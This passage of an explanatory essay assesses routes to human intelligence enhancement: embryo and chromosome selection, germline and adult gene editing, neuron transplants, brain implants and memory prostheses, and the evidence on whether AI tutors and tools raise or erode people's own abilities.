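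In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) concluded that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years, but that large effects could build up over several generations. Their projections assume that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a score that captures half of all the variance in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 11.5 points. They estimated that five such rounds would add less than 65 points, and ten rounds less than 130.

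Today's scores are weaker. At the accuracy companies now claim, one round adds about 7.3 points, so five rounds would add at most 37 and ten at most 73. The real gains would be smaller because each round uses up some of the variation the next one needs. Inbreeding would make this worse if every embryo came from the same couple. The second round would then have to cross brothers with sisters, and more embryos would inherit two copies of a harmful recessive variant. A laboratory could avoid inbreeding by starting with several couples, but with eight founders the child would inherit only about an eighth of its DNA from each.

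### Making eggs and sperm

Nobody can yet turn human stem cells into working eggs or sperm. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory. Some became healthy pups, but only about 3 per cent of the embryos survived to birth. By 2024 a Japanese team had taken human stem cells as far as the early precursors of eggs and sperm. In 2025 researchers in Oregon instead put the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. They made 82 eggs that could be fertilised. About 9 per cent of these developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

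The hardest part is the epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks on DNA and its packaging that determines which genes a cell can use. As the body makes eggs and sperm, it erases most of these marks and adds new ones. For about a hundred genes, the marks leave only the mother's or only the father's copy active. A child who lacks the father's active copies in one region of chromosome 15, even if every gene there is intact, has Prader–Willi syndrome, which causes constant hunger and learning difficulties.

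Cloning shows that an embryo with the right genes can still fail if its epigenetic marks are wrong. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep put adult nuclei into 277 eggs and got one lamb. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wants to create people 7 standard deviations above the mean, says the main bottleneck is producing a cell with the correct epigenetic state. He thinks we already know enough about which genome to aim for, and that building a cell with that genome is probably not very hard.

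### Choosing chromosomes one by one

An embryo is a package. If it has an excellent chromosome 3 and a poor chromosome 8, the parents must take both. Chromosome selection would let a laboratory assemble a cell from the best available copy of each one. Suppose all 44 non-sex chromosomes contribute equally to the variance in a polygenic score. Choosing the best of $m$ copies for each place would raise the score by

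$$\sqrt{44} \times E_m$$

standard deviations, where $E_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ random draws, as in the formula for choosing embryos. Each parent has two copies of each chromosome, so for one couple $m$ is 2, $E_m$ is 0.56 and the gain is 3.7 standard deviations. Choosing the best of ten whole embryos raises the score by only 1.1. With ten copies to choose from for every place, which would take ten donors, the gain would be about 10. Real chromosomes differ in length, which lowers these figures slightly.

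Biologists have moved single chromosomes between cultured cells for decades, but the procedure is inefficient, and here they would have to replace dozens without damaging any. The finished cell would also need the right epigenetic marks. Benson-Tilsen suggests taking chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already have these marks. But sequencing a sperm's DNA destroys the sperm, so biologists would need another way to find out which chromosomes they were using.

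He also describes iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number. If biologists could trigger it in cells that then kept growing in a dish, they could sequence the resulting cells, fuse the best two and repeat, without making eggs and embryos in every round. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise a score by more than 10 standard deviations in a few months for roughly $100,000. But nobody has developed the necessary kind of meiosis, and the final cell would still have the wrong marks.

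### Why 10 standard deviations become 3.3

Raising a polygenic score by 10 standard deviations does not raise intelligence by 10, because the score predicts intelligence imperfectly. If both are measured in standard deviations, a person whose score is 1 above average has an expected IQ of $r$ above average, where $r$ is the correlation between them. The expected values then have a standard deviation of $r$ and a variance of $r^2$, so the share of variance that a score explains is the square of its correlation. To get back from the variance explained to the expected gain, we take the square root:

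$$\text{gain in IQ} = 15 \times \sqrt{R^2} \times \text{rise in score}$$

Benson-Tilsen starts from a published score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, and rounds this down to a ninth. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that, or a third, so raising the score by 10 standard deviations would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. At that accuracy, his target of 7 standard deviations of IQ would require raising the score by 21, unless the parents were already far above average.

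| Method | Rise in score (standard deviations) | IQ points if r is 0.33 | IQ points if r is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten embryos, once | 1.1 | 5 | 7 |
| Best copy of each chromosome, one couple | 3.7 | 19 | 25 |
| Best of ten embryos, five rounds | at most 5.4 | 27 | 37 |
| Best of ten copies of each chromosome | 10 | 51 | 69 |

The relevant accuracy is again how well a score predicts differences between siblings. If a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance explained only a third as much between siblings, as scores for education do, $r$ would be 0.2 and raising the score by 10 standard deviations would add 30 IQ points. If the companies' figure of about 0.45 is right, the same rise would add 68.

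This range still assumes that the relationship stays the same at scores nobody has ever had. On a normal curve, about one person in 10²³ would score 10 standard deviations above average. Researchers estimated $r$ from people who were nearly all within 4 standard deviations of average, so using the square root is a guess for scores this extreme, although it is correct for moderate ones.

### Are 100 standard deviations available?

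The physicist Stephen Hsu went much further in Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, writing that improving all the thousands of relevant genetic variants at once could raise intelligence by "very roughly" 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000.

The figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose $N$ variants affect intelligence, each has two equally common versions, and each favourable copy adds the same small amount $a$. Everyone has two copies of each variant, so the average person carries $N$ of the $2N$ possible favourable copies. Supplying the rest would add $Na$. The standard deviation of the total among ordinary people is only $a\sqrt{N/2}$, because each person's good and bad luck mostly cancels out. Dividing one by the other, and converting to standard deviations of IQ, gives

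$$\text{maximum gain} = h\sqrt{2N}$$

where $h^2$ is the share of the variance in IQ that these variants explain. With 10,000 variants and a share of one half, the answer is 100.

Applying the same formula to height gives an impossible result. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) note in *Heritable polygenic editing* that a score built from about 12,000 variants predicts differences in height with a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres. Multiplying 4 centimetres by √24,000 gives more than 6 metres of extra height, which would make an adult about 8 metres tall. No human skeleton or heart could support a body that size. The calculation correctly counts how many "tall" versions most people lack, but effects that add up among people between 1.5 and 2 metres tall cannot keep adding up indefinitely.

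Selective breeding gives Hsu's view some support. In 1957 a typical meat chicken weighed about 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks, while a 2005 breed given the same feed weighed 4.2 kilograms. Breeders had moved the average far beyond the original range, which shows that variation already present in a population can produce extreme results. But the modern birds are also prone to lameness and heart failure. Breeders also made these changes over dozens of generations, raising live birds each time and discarding the failures. Changing many human genes at once would skip those intermediate generations, so any faults would first be discovered in a child.

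Hsu's estimate therefore suggests that genetic variation is unlikely to run out soon, but it gives no reason to expect an IQ of 1,000. A gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations is much more plausible because people with such abilities already exist, although nobody altered their genomes to raise their intelligence.

### Editing instead of selecting

Embryo selection can only choose among combinations of genetic variants that arise by chance. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm directly, and the child can pass the change on. Visscher and colleagues modelled the effects of editing several variants in the same embryo. In their model, changing ten would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent, and of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The risk of major depression would fall less, from 15 per cent to 9 per cent.

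They did not model intelligence, which a few edits would be unlikely to raise much. The largest effects in their model come from rare protective variants that most people lack. For most traits, a typical variant shifts the average by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, which for IQ would be 0.15 points. Gaining 30 points would therefore take at least 200 edits. If each edit worked 99 per cent of the time, only 13 per cent of embryos would have all 200.

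Gene editing requires better information than embryo selection does. Many variants in a polygenic score are only markers for a nearby cause. Markers are usually good enough for choosing among embryos, because neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so an embryo with the marker probably has the cause as well. But editing only the marker achieves nothing, or alters some other trait by accident. In the model, the benefit for a trait such as blood pressure falls in proportion to the share of variants misidentified, so if half of the 200 variants were only markers, the 30 points would shrink to 15. For heart disease, misidentifying the two most important variants shrank the predicted reduction in risk from 32-fold to less than 10-fold.

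Visscher and colleagues also describe other obstacles. Scientists have identified very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty. A variant's effect can depend on the environment and the rest of the genome, though most genetic effects seem to simply add up. Many variants influence several traits, and some that protect against one disease increase the risk of another. A very large change in one trait might even prevent an embryo from surviving. They still think that editing tens or hundreds of variants could become technically possible in about 30 years.

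Nature published a reply by Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell, whose title called embryo editing against disease "unsafe and unproven" and the predictions "rosy". The two sides agree on many of the obstacles and differ mainly on how much weight to give a calculation that leaves them out. The critics have the stronger case on anything a clinic might offer soon. The calculation is still useful for showing which traits would respond to a few edits, and on that evidence intelligence is unlikely to be one of them.

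### What laboratories had done by late 2026

In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, the first known children from edited embryos. He had tried to make them immune to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5, and he later went to prison for the experiment. People without a working copy of CCR5 resist most strains of HIV, but they seem to be more vulnerable to West Nile virus.

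He used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Early human embryos repair these breaks badly and can lose large pieces of a chromosome. Base editors are gentler. They nick one strand and chemically change a single letter, for example so that the cell reads an A as a G.

Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, compared the two methods. The team, led from Columbia University, used eggs and fertilised eggs donated for research. They targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin. When they injected the editor as a ready-made protein, 61 per cent of the 77 cells they examined had the intended PCSK9 change in both copies, 23 per cent had it in one and 16 per cent in neither. About a third of the embryos given the protein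 developed for several days. None of the 19 given the editor as RNA instructions got past the first few cell divisions.

Seven of the nine embryos that the team could check after the four-cell stage were mosaics, meaning that their cells differed, with the PCSK9 edit in some copies of the gene and not in others. Clinics test a few cells from an embryo's outer layer, which later forms the placenta, so testing a mosaic may not reveal what the fetus carries. The PCSK9 editor made almost no unintended changes at the sites tested, but the haemoglobin editor altered 11 of 14 suspected sites elsewhere in the genome, one of them in about 37 per cent of the DNA sequences read.

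The June preprint reported no large deletions after base editing. When Nature published the work in September, the title no longer included "without chromosomal alterations". AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that large deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR-Cas9. Dieter Egli, who led the study, said the method was not currently safe to use in patients.

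*Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower et al., 2026) used the same kind of tool to disable a gene and learn what it does in early development. Neither study is close to raising intelligence. Jerabek and colleagues had trouble getting uniform results when they changed one or two sites, and neither team tried to alter a trait that depends on thousands of sites.

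Even so, commercial interest is growing. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that Nucleus, which sells IQ predictions for embryos, will fund the next stage of Egli's research. Nucleus's chief clinical officer co-authored the study. The researchers plan to look for ways to avoid mosaics and to try editing embryos of about 100 cells. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes scientists' concern that Americans are becoming more accepting of editing for enhancement.

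### What the law forbids

In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. British law lets licensed researchers edit embryos and study them for up to 14 days, but not transfer them to a womb. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime after the He case.

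The United States has no such federal criminal law. Since the end of 2015, Congress has repeatedly used the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would involve an edited embryo, and no trial can legally start without the agency's permission. The federal government also does not fund research on human embryos, but private money can pay for work like Egli's.

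A change in the law would not necessarily allow enhancement. The American National Academies recommend that doctors consider introducing only variants that are common in people, a rule that Jerabek and colleagues say would exclude both of their own edits. Many variants in a genetic score for IQ would qualify, but the Academies would also limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene.

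### Editing the adult brain

None of these methods would help anyone already alive. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a 2023 essay on the internet forum LessWrong, proposed changing hundreds of genetic variants in the brain cells of living adults. Doctors would inject gene editors packed into viruses or tiny fat particles. Editing an adult's brain cells would not affect their children, so the laws on embryos do not apply. Regulators have approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, but they would be far stricter about a risky procedure for a healthy person.

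The first difficulty is getting the editors into the brain. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's liver disease with a base editor made for his particular mutation. The editor was carried in fat particles, which the liver readily absorbs from the blood, but the blood–brain barrier keeps most of them out of the brain. Viruses can enter the brain, but a common type is too small to carry a whole base editor, and the immune system may attack the virus if it is given a second time. The editors would then have to reach billions of cells and make the same long list of changes in each. *A hit for base editing* discusses the treatment of an inherited epilepsy in mice, where the aim was to correct a single mutation.

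Safety is also a problem. Doctors can discard an embryo with a bad edit, but they cannot remove badly edited cells scattered through someone's brain. The brain almost never replaces its neurons, and a harmful edit in one of its dividing cells could lead to cancer.

Even a perfect edit may come too late if the variant acts while the brain is growing. Benson-Tilsen adds that in an adult, the periods when a child learns most easily have passed, damage has built up, and many cells will not receive the edits. He puts an optimistic ceiling at 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but this is a judgement, and he labels the numbers in the same essay's summary table as made up. A rough calculation also suggests that the ceiling is optimistic. If half the relevant cells received the edits, and half of each edit's effect were still available in adulthood, edits that would add 60 points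 in an embryo would add 15 in an adult. Reaching the top of his range would take edits that would add 180 points in an embryo.

### Adding neurons

Benson-Tilsen also considers growing more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplanting them into an adult's brain. That would add only about a tenth of 1 per cent to the brain's neurons, but it is many more than doctors have transplanted so far. In a trial published in 2025, surgeons gave people with Parkinson's disease up to 2.7 million cells on each side of the brain. The cells survived and seemed to produce dopamine. Dopamine can help without precise wiring, but neurons meant to improve reasoning would have to form useful connections with the right cells. One reader who had spent years studying such methods replied to Benson-Tilsen that badly connected neurons are a bigger problem than too few neurons.

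The most suggestive result comes from a 2013 experiment in which American researchers transplanted human glial progenitors, which develop into the brain's supporting cells, into newborn mice. The animals later learned several tasks faster than ordinary mice. This is weak evidence that such a transplant would help adult humans, because the cells spread through brains that were still growing, and human brains already have human glia.

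## Do brain implants and AI tools make the person more intelligent?

Surgeons have put electrodes into the brains of dozens of people with paralysis. These brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or do both. Some patients who could no longer speak now hold conversations through them, but no published trial has shown a gain in general ability. Nobody has transplanted neurons to make a healthy person cleverer either. AI tools need no surgery and can help people do far more than they could alone. Their effect on the person's own ability is less certain, and in some experiments people who lost the tool did worse than people who had never had it.

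### How electrodes read and write

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect the change. Software counts these pulses, and a program called a decoder turns the counts into commands. Engineers train the decoder on recordings of the person attempting movements they have asked for. A simple decoder for a computer cursor calculates

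$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i \mathbf{w}_i f_i$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the cursor's velocity, $f_i$ is how far the pulse rate at electrode $i$ is above or below its average, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is an arrow that the program has learned for that electrode. If an electrode is busiest when the person tries to move right, its arrow points right, and a burst of pulses there pushes the cursor that way.

Decoding speech takes more steps. News India Times' *She lost her voice* explains that someone who tries to say "p" still produces the brain activity for that sound even if the lips no longer respond. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that estimates every 80 milliseconds which sound the person is attempting. A language model then finds the likeliest sequence of words in a vocabulary of 125,000. If the sounds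 fit both "I am getting hot" and "I am getting hop", it outputs the first, so some of the accuracy comes from the patterns of English rather than from the brain signals.

An electrode writes to the brain by delivering a small pulse of current that makes nearby neurons fire. This is cruder than reading because the pulse excites many cells at once, regardless of their normal functions. It can still be useful. Keith Thomas broke his neck in a pool in 2020, and implants that bypass the injury now let him feed himself and feel his dog's fur (Toohey, 2026, *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog*).

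### What patients have regained

The participant in Card and colleagues' study is a man in his forties with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. His carers spend about 20 minutes a day setting up the equipment, and he operates it himself. Over nearly two years he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

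The newest decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right when he copied sentences from a screen. In everyday use, only 53.3 per cent of his sentences came out exactly right at the first attempt. He corrected another 12.9 per cent and rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors fell on words independently, everyday accuracy per word was about $0.533^{1/10.7}$, or 94 per cent. For most of the period of everyday use, he had older decoders. He also switched to mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring but less accurate.

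Progress has nevertheless been quick. In 2023 *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported errors in nearly one word in four. Other patients type by trying to move their paralysed fingers, as Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes. Participants in trials by Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, do something similar by linking ten letters to ten imagined fingers, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

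| Method | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Attempted speech with sound, copying sentences (Card and colleagues) | 31 | under 1% |
| Silent attempted speech, copying sentences (Card and colleagues) | 50 | 3.5% |
| Attempted typing (Scientific American) | 22 | 1.6% |
| Imagined typing (Neuralink) | up to 40 | no figure |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | |

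Researchers usually measure cursor control by asking people to click on squares in a grid. The rate in bits a second is

$$B = \frac{(c - w)\,\log_2(N-1)}{t}$$

where $N$ is the number of squares, and $c$ and $w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong clicks in $t$ seconds. Someone who makes 36 correct clicks and 2 wrong ones in a minute on a grid of 36 squares scores 2.9 bits a second, which is also the average that Card and colleagues report for their participant. In 2017 the best of three patients in a Stanford study reached 3.7 (Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*). Neuralink says that people using a mouse average 8 to 10, that several of its participants have reached this range, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week (Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026)). These are the company's own figures. If they are right,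 the best implants let paralysed people point at things about as fast as everyone else does. That is a wonderful result for the patients, but it gives a healthy person little reason to have brain surgery.

### The companies in late 2026

At the end of January 2026, Neuralink had 21 participants and was running trials in four countries. Musk had predicted in 2024 that a thousand people would have the implant by 2026 (Clubic, *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*). Tesla Mag reports that no health authority had approved any of the company's devices for general use by the end of October. In November, Neuralink announced that the American regulator had agreed to a pivotal trial of its implant for people with paralysis (*Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026)). A pivotal trial normally decides whether a device wins approval. Blindsight, the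 company's implant for blind people, had not yet been tried in a human.

Electrodes can also stop working. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled out of his brain within weeks, and only about 400 of the second patient's 1,024 electrodes worked. The company says signals have improved in 18 of the next 20 patients after the first, and that its device has caused no serious harm. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews the wider evidence and finds that studies have small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. Tu does not consider any type of implant generally safe. A patient who cannot speak may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person has much less to gain.

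Other companies are at an earlier stage. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first trial participant, a Michigan woman with a motor neuron disease, had spoken to her grandchildren by phone in words she chose herself. The company's device uses more than 400 electrodes. Synchron places its electrodes in blood vessels to avoid cutting into the brain. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, launched in January with $252 million. It hopes to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue, and says it is thinking "in decades rather than years" (Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026)). Bridge Neurotech, another ultrasound company, raised $13.5 million in October (Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026)).

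Ultrasound could cover much more of the brain than electrodes can. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, a company developing the method, states that a thousand electrodes can capture no more than 0.001 per cent of the brain. Aleph hopes to record a million separate points through the skull. But the method tracks blood flow, which responds to neural activity over seconds, and each point covers thousands of neurons. It also only records activity, so sending signals into the brain would require another method.

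Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown that the technology is safe, according to Contrary Research. So far, everyone in these trials has been a patient.

### Memory prostheses

A device that helped the brain store memories might improve thinking, although reading commands from the brain does not. A memory prosthesis records activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, and stimulates it with a pattern meant to imitate successful storage. The pattern matters because steady high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often makes memory worse.

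The first human trial used a separate model for each patient to predict, from activity in one part of the hippocampus, how another part should respond. The device then delivered that response in real time. Eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury improved by about 35 per cent on a picture-recognition task (*Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*).

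*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to strengthen memories of particular kinds of picture. The 14 volunteers had epilepsy and already had electrodes in place to locate their seizures. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus while the volunteers looked at pictures from five categories, such as animals and tools, then derived a fixed pattern of pulses for each person and category. In a later session, they delivered the matching pattern through the electrodes for four seconds as a new picture appeared, and afterwards tested whether the person recognised it.

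Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category. Improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, but stimulation still made memory worse in many cases. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9 per cent of the combinations changed, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. Nearly all the improvements occurred in that group. The half of the volunteers with intact memory gained little.

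This looks more like partial repair than enhancement. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns were not very accurate, so a better version might help people with good memories too. But recognising pictures is one narrow skill, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* still describes the approach as largely exploratory. Nobody has reported testing such a device in a healthy person or raising anyone's general ability with one.

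### Screens as brain-computer interfaces

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, favour making people more intelligent but expect little from implants. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that screens already send information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is very good at taking in words. In their view, an implant that merely delivered the same words to another part of the brain would achieve nothing new. To teach faster than reading does, it would have to connect with a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills in the right way, and scientists don't know how the brain stores any of these.

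A screen can display a page of 500 words in a sixtieth of a second, but an adult reading at about 240 words a minute needs about two minutes to read it, some 7,500 times as long. Most of the delay comes from moving the eyes and understanding the words. With an implant that bypassed the eyes, the reader would still need time to understand the words.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about output, arguing that keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat. Musk disagrees. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that implants would reach 100 and then 1,000 bits a second, and perhaps a megabit within five years (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*). At five bits a word, a megabit a second is 200,000 words, or about two novels, every second. Nobody can compose nearly that fast, and if deliberate behaviour really carries only about 10 bits a second, most of a faster connection's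 capacity would go unused. Paradromics claims in *Think Fast* that its device can carry over 200 bits a second, but that benchmark doesn't show how quickly a person can decide what to send.

The optimists have a better case when the information isn't verbal. Controlling a robotic body means coordinating many joints at once, and an implant might convey a mental image that would take an hour to draw. The screen argument also doesn't apply to memory prostheses, which change how the brain handles information after it arrives. The argument is strong against the idea of downloading knowledge but weaker against implants in general.

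### A million connections

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that linking a brain to a computer would help much with difficult, creative thinking, because nobody knows what the computer should calculate and send back. He is more hopeful about linking brain tissue to brain tissue. Electrodes would read signals in one region and write them into another with few natural connections to it, and the neurons at each end would learn to use the link. Wires carry signals faster than nerve fibres and take up less room, so this might get around one of the brain's physical limits.

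He estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they enter. Going from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to a million would take about ten doublings. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, reaching a million would take about 70 years, though well-funded companies may move faster.

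The figure of a million connections is a guess, and the brain's natural connections suggest that the number alone determines little about intelligence. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, yet a person with two working eyes is no more intelligent than a person with one. About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the brain. People born without them often have trouble with complex new problems, but some have IQs in the normal range. If a brain can lack 200 million connections and still reach a normal score, adding one million may raise intelligence less than Benson-Tilsen hopes, unless engineers choose very well where to put them.

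He thinks linking two people's brains might bring benefits with perhaps a hundredth as many connections, which is close to what engineers can already build. The pair could exchange signals faster than by talking, and perhaps share hunches that neither could put into words. But he is unsure whether they would be much better at solving hard problems. Two people who talk can already divide the work and correct each other's mistakes.

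Some of his readers expect more. One, who had researched brain-computer interfaces for several years, thought he was underestimating them. Another asked whether someone who could instantly recall any fact and solve any mathematical problem through an implant wouldn't be smarter. A third answered in effect that memory, stored knowledge and calculation are easy to add, like plug-ins, while critical thinking and speed of understanding are core abilities. Such additions would be useful, but phones already provide most of them.

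In November 2026, a participant in Neuralink's speech trial used his implant to instruct an agent based on Grok, an AI system, which then carried out tasks on his computer (Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026)). The company published no figures for speed or accuracy. This could greatly help a man who cannot speak. But anyone who can type can give the agent the same instructions, so the implant restores access to the tool, and any extra intelligence comes from the AI.

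### The pair and the person

Whether an AI tool makes its user more intelligent depends on whether we test the person with the tool or without it. A student who solves twice as many problems with a chatbot may have learned a great deal, learned nothing, or become worse at solving problems alone.

Defenders of the extended mind thesis would reject this distinction. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the thesis in *The Extended Mind* (1998), where they imagined two people going to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that a process we would count as part of thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens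 outside. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook would be no fairer than testing Inga after a stroke had damaged her memory.

Critics such as the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. An AI system also fits the argument less well than the notebook. Otto wrote down the address himself and believed it at the time, whereas a chatbot gives its user new claims that may be false. If the user checks each claim, the chatbot is more like an adviser than a memory. If the user accepts every claim without checking, the chatbot meets the condition of automatic trust, but its mistakes then become part of what the user believes.

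Whichever view of the mind is right, an employer whose staff always have the tool may care only about how well person and tool perform together. But people need enough ability themselves to notice when the tool is wrong, and they need it most on unfamiliar problems. Only ability that remains without the tool therefore counts towards substantial enhancement.

### Learning with an AI tutor

Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school with and without help from AI (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). In each of four lessons, a teacher explained a maths topic, and the pupils practised it and then took a test without help. During practice, some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided revealing the answer, and the rest had only their books and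 notes.

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI but 17 per cent worse in the test that followed, though they did not think they had learned less. Many had asked the chatbot for the answer. Pupils who used the version that gave hints did 127 per cent better in practice but about the same as those without AI in the test, so there was no measurable gain in what they could do alone.

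*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues, describes a Harvard trial with a more positive result. Each of 194 physics students learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in an hour-long class built around group problem-solving. The tutor had step-by-step solutions from the teachers and instructions to reveal only one step at a time. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 4.5 after the AI tutor and 3.5 after the class. The gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, though the typical student spent only 49 minutes using it.

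These trials are fairly consistent with each other. Learners can end up worse off when a tool does the work for them, but they can learn a lot when it makes them do the work themselves. Erler and Müller describe a similar choice in proposals for AI that gives moral advice, which could either recommend the best action based on the user's values or use Socratic questioning until the user had thought the matter through. The trials also differed in whom they studied, as the Harvard students were older and more selected than the Turkish pupils. The Harvard students took the test soon after the lesson, so their trial doesn't show how much they remembered months later. It also didn't test whether they became better at anything except physics. If AI tutors make schooling more effective, they might eventually add to the IQ gains that schooling produces, but nobody has yet shown this.

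Adults at work face the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, which everyone took without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks only slightly faster, and that difference could have been due to chance. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score much better than those who let it write everything, but they chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. Shen and Tamkin did the research for Anthropic, which sells a popular AI coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result.

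### Losing a skill

People might also lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and their colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible growths on the video from inside the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

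A fall of a fifth in a few months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study was observational, and other things could explain the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and the clinics were busier in the second period, which may have left doctors more tired or rushed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline. A randomised trial in which some doctors worked without AI throughout would be much more convincing. Even a real loss might be acceptable if doctors always had the AI and it more than made up the difference, though clinics would then depend on the AI never failing.

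### When the pair does worse than the machine

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were better than the AI, at 81 per cent to 73 per cent, and the pair reached 90 per cent.

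A simple model shows why a weaker partner so easily does harm. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the machine is right with probability $m$. The person overrules it in a fraction $a$ of the cases where it is wrong and a fraction $b$ of those where it is right. The pair is then right with probability

$$m + (1-m)\,a - m\,b$$

which is greater than $m$ only if

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

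If a machine is right 73 per cent of the time, the person using it must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, or the two together will do worse than the machine alone. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio rises to 19. People who know the subject may manage a ratio of 2.7, but 19 requires them to be unusually good at telling when the machine is wrong.

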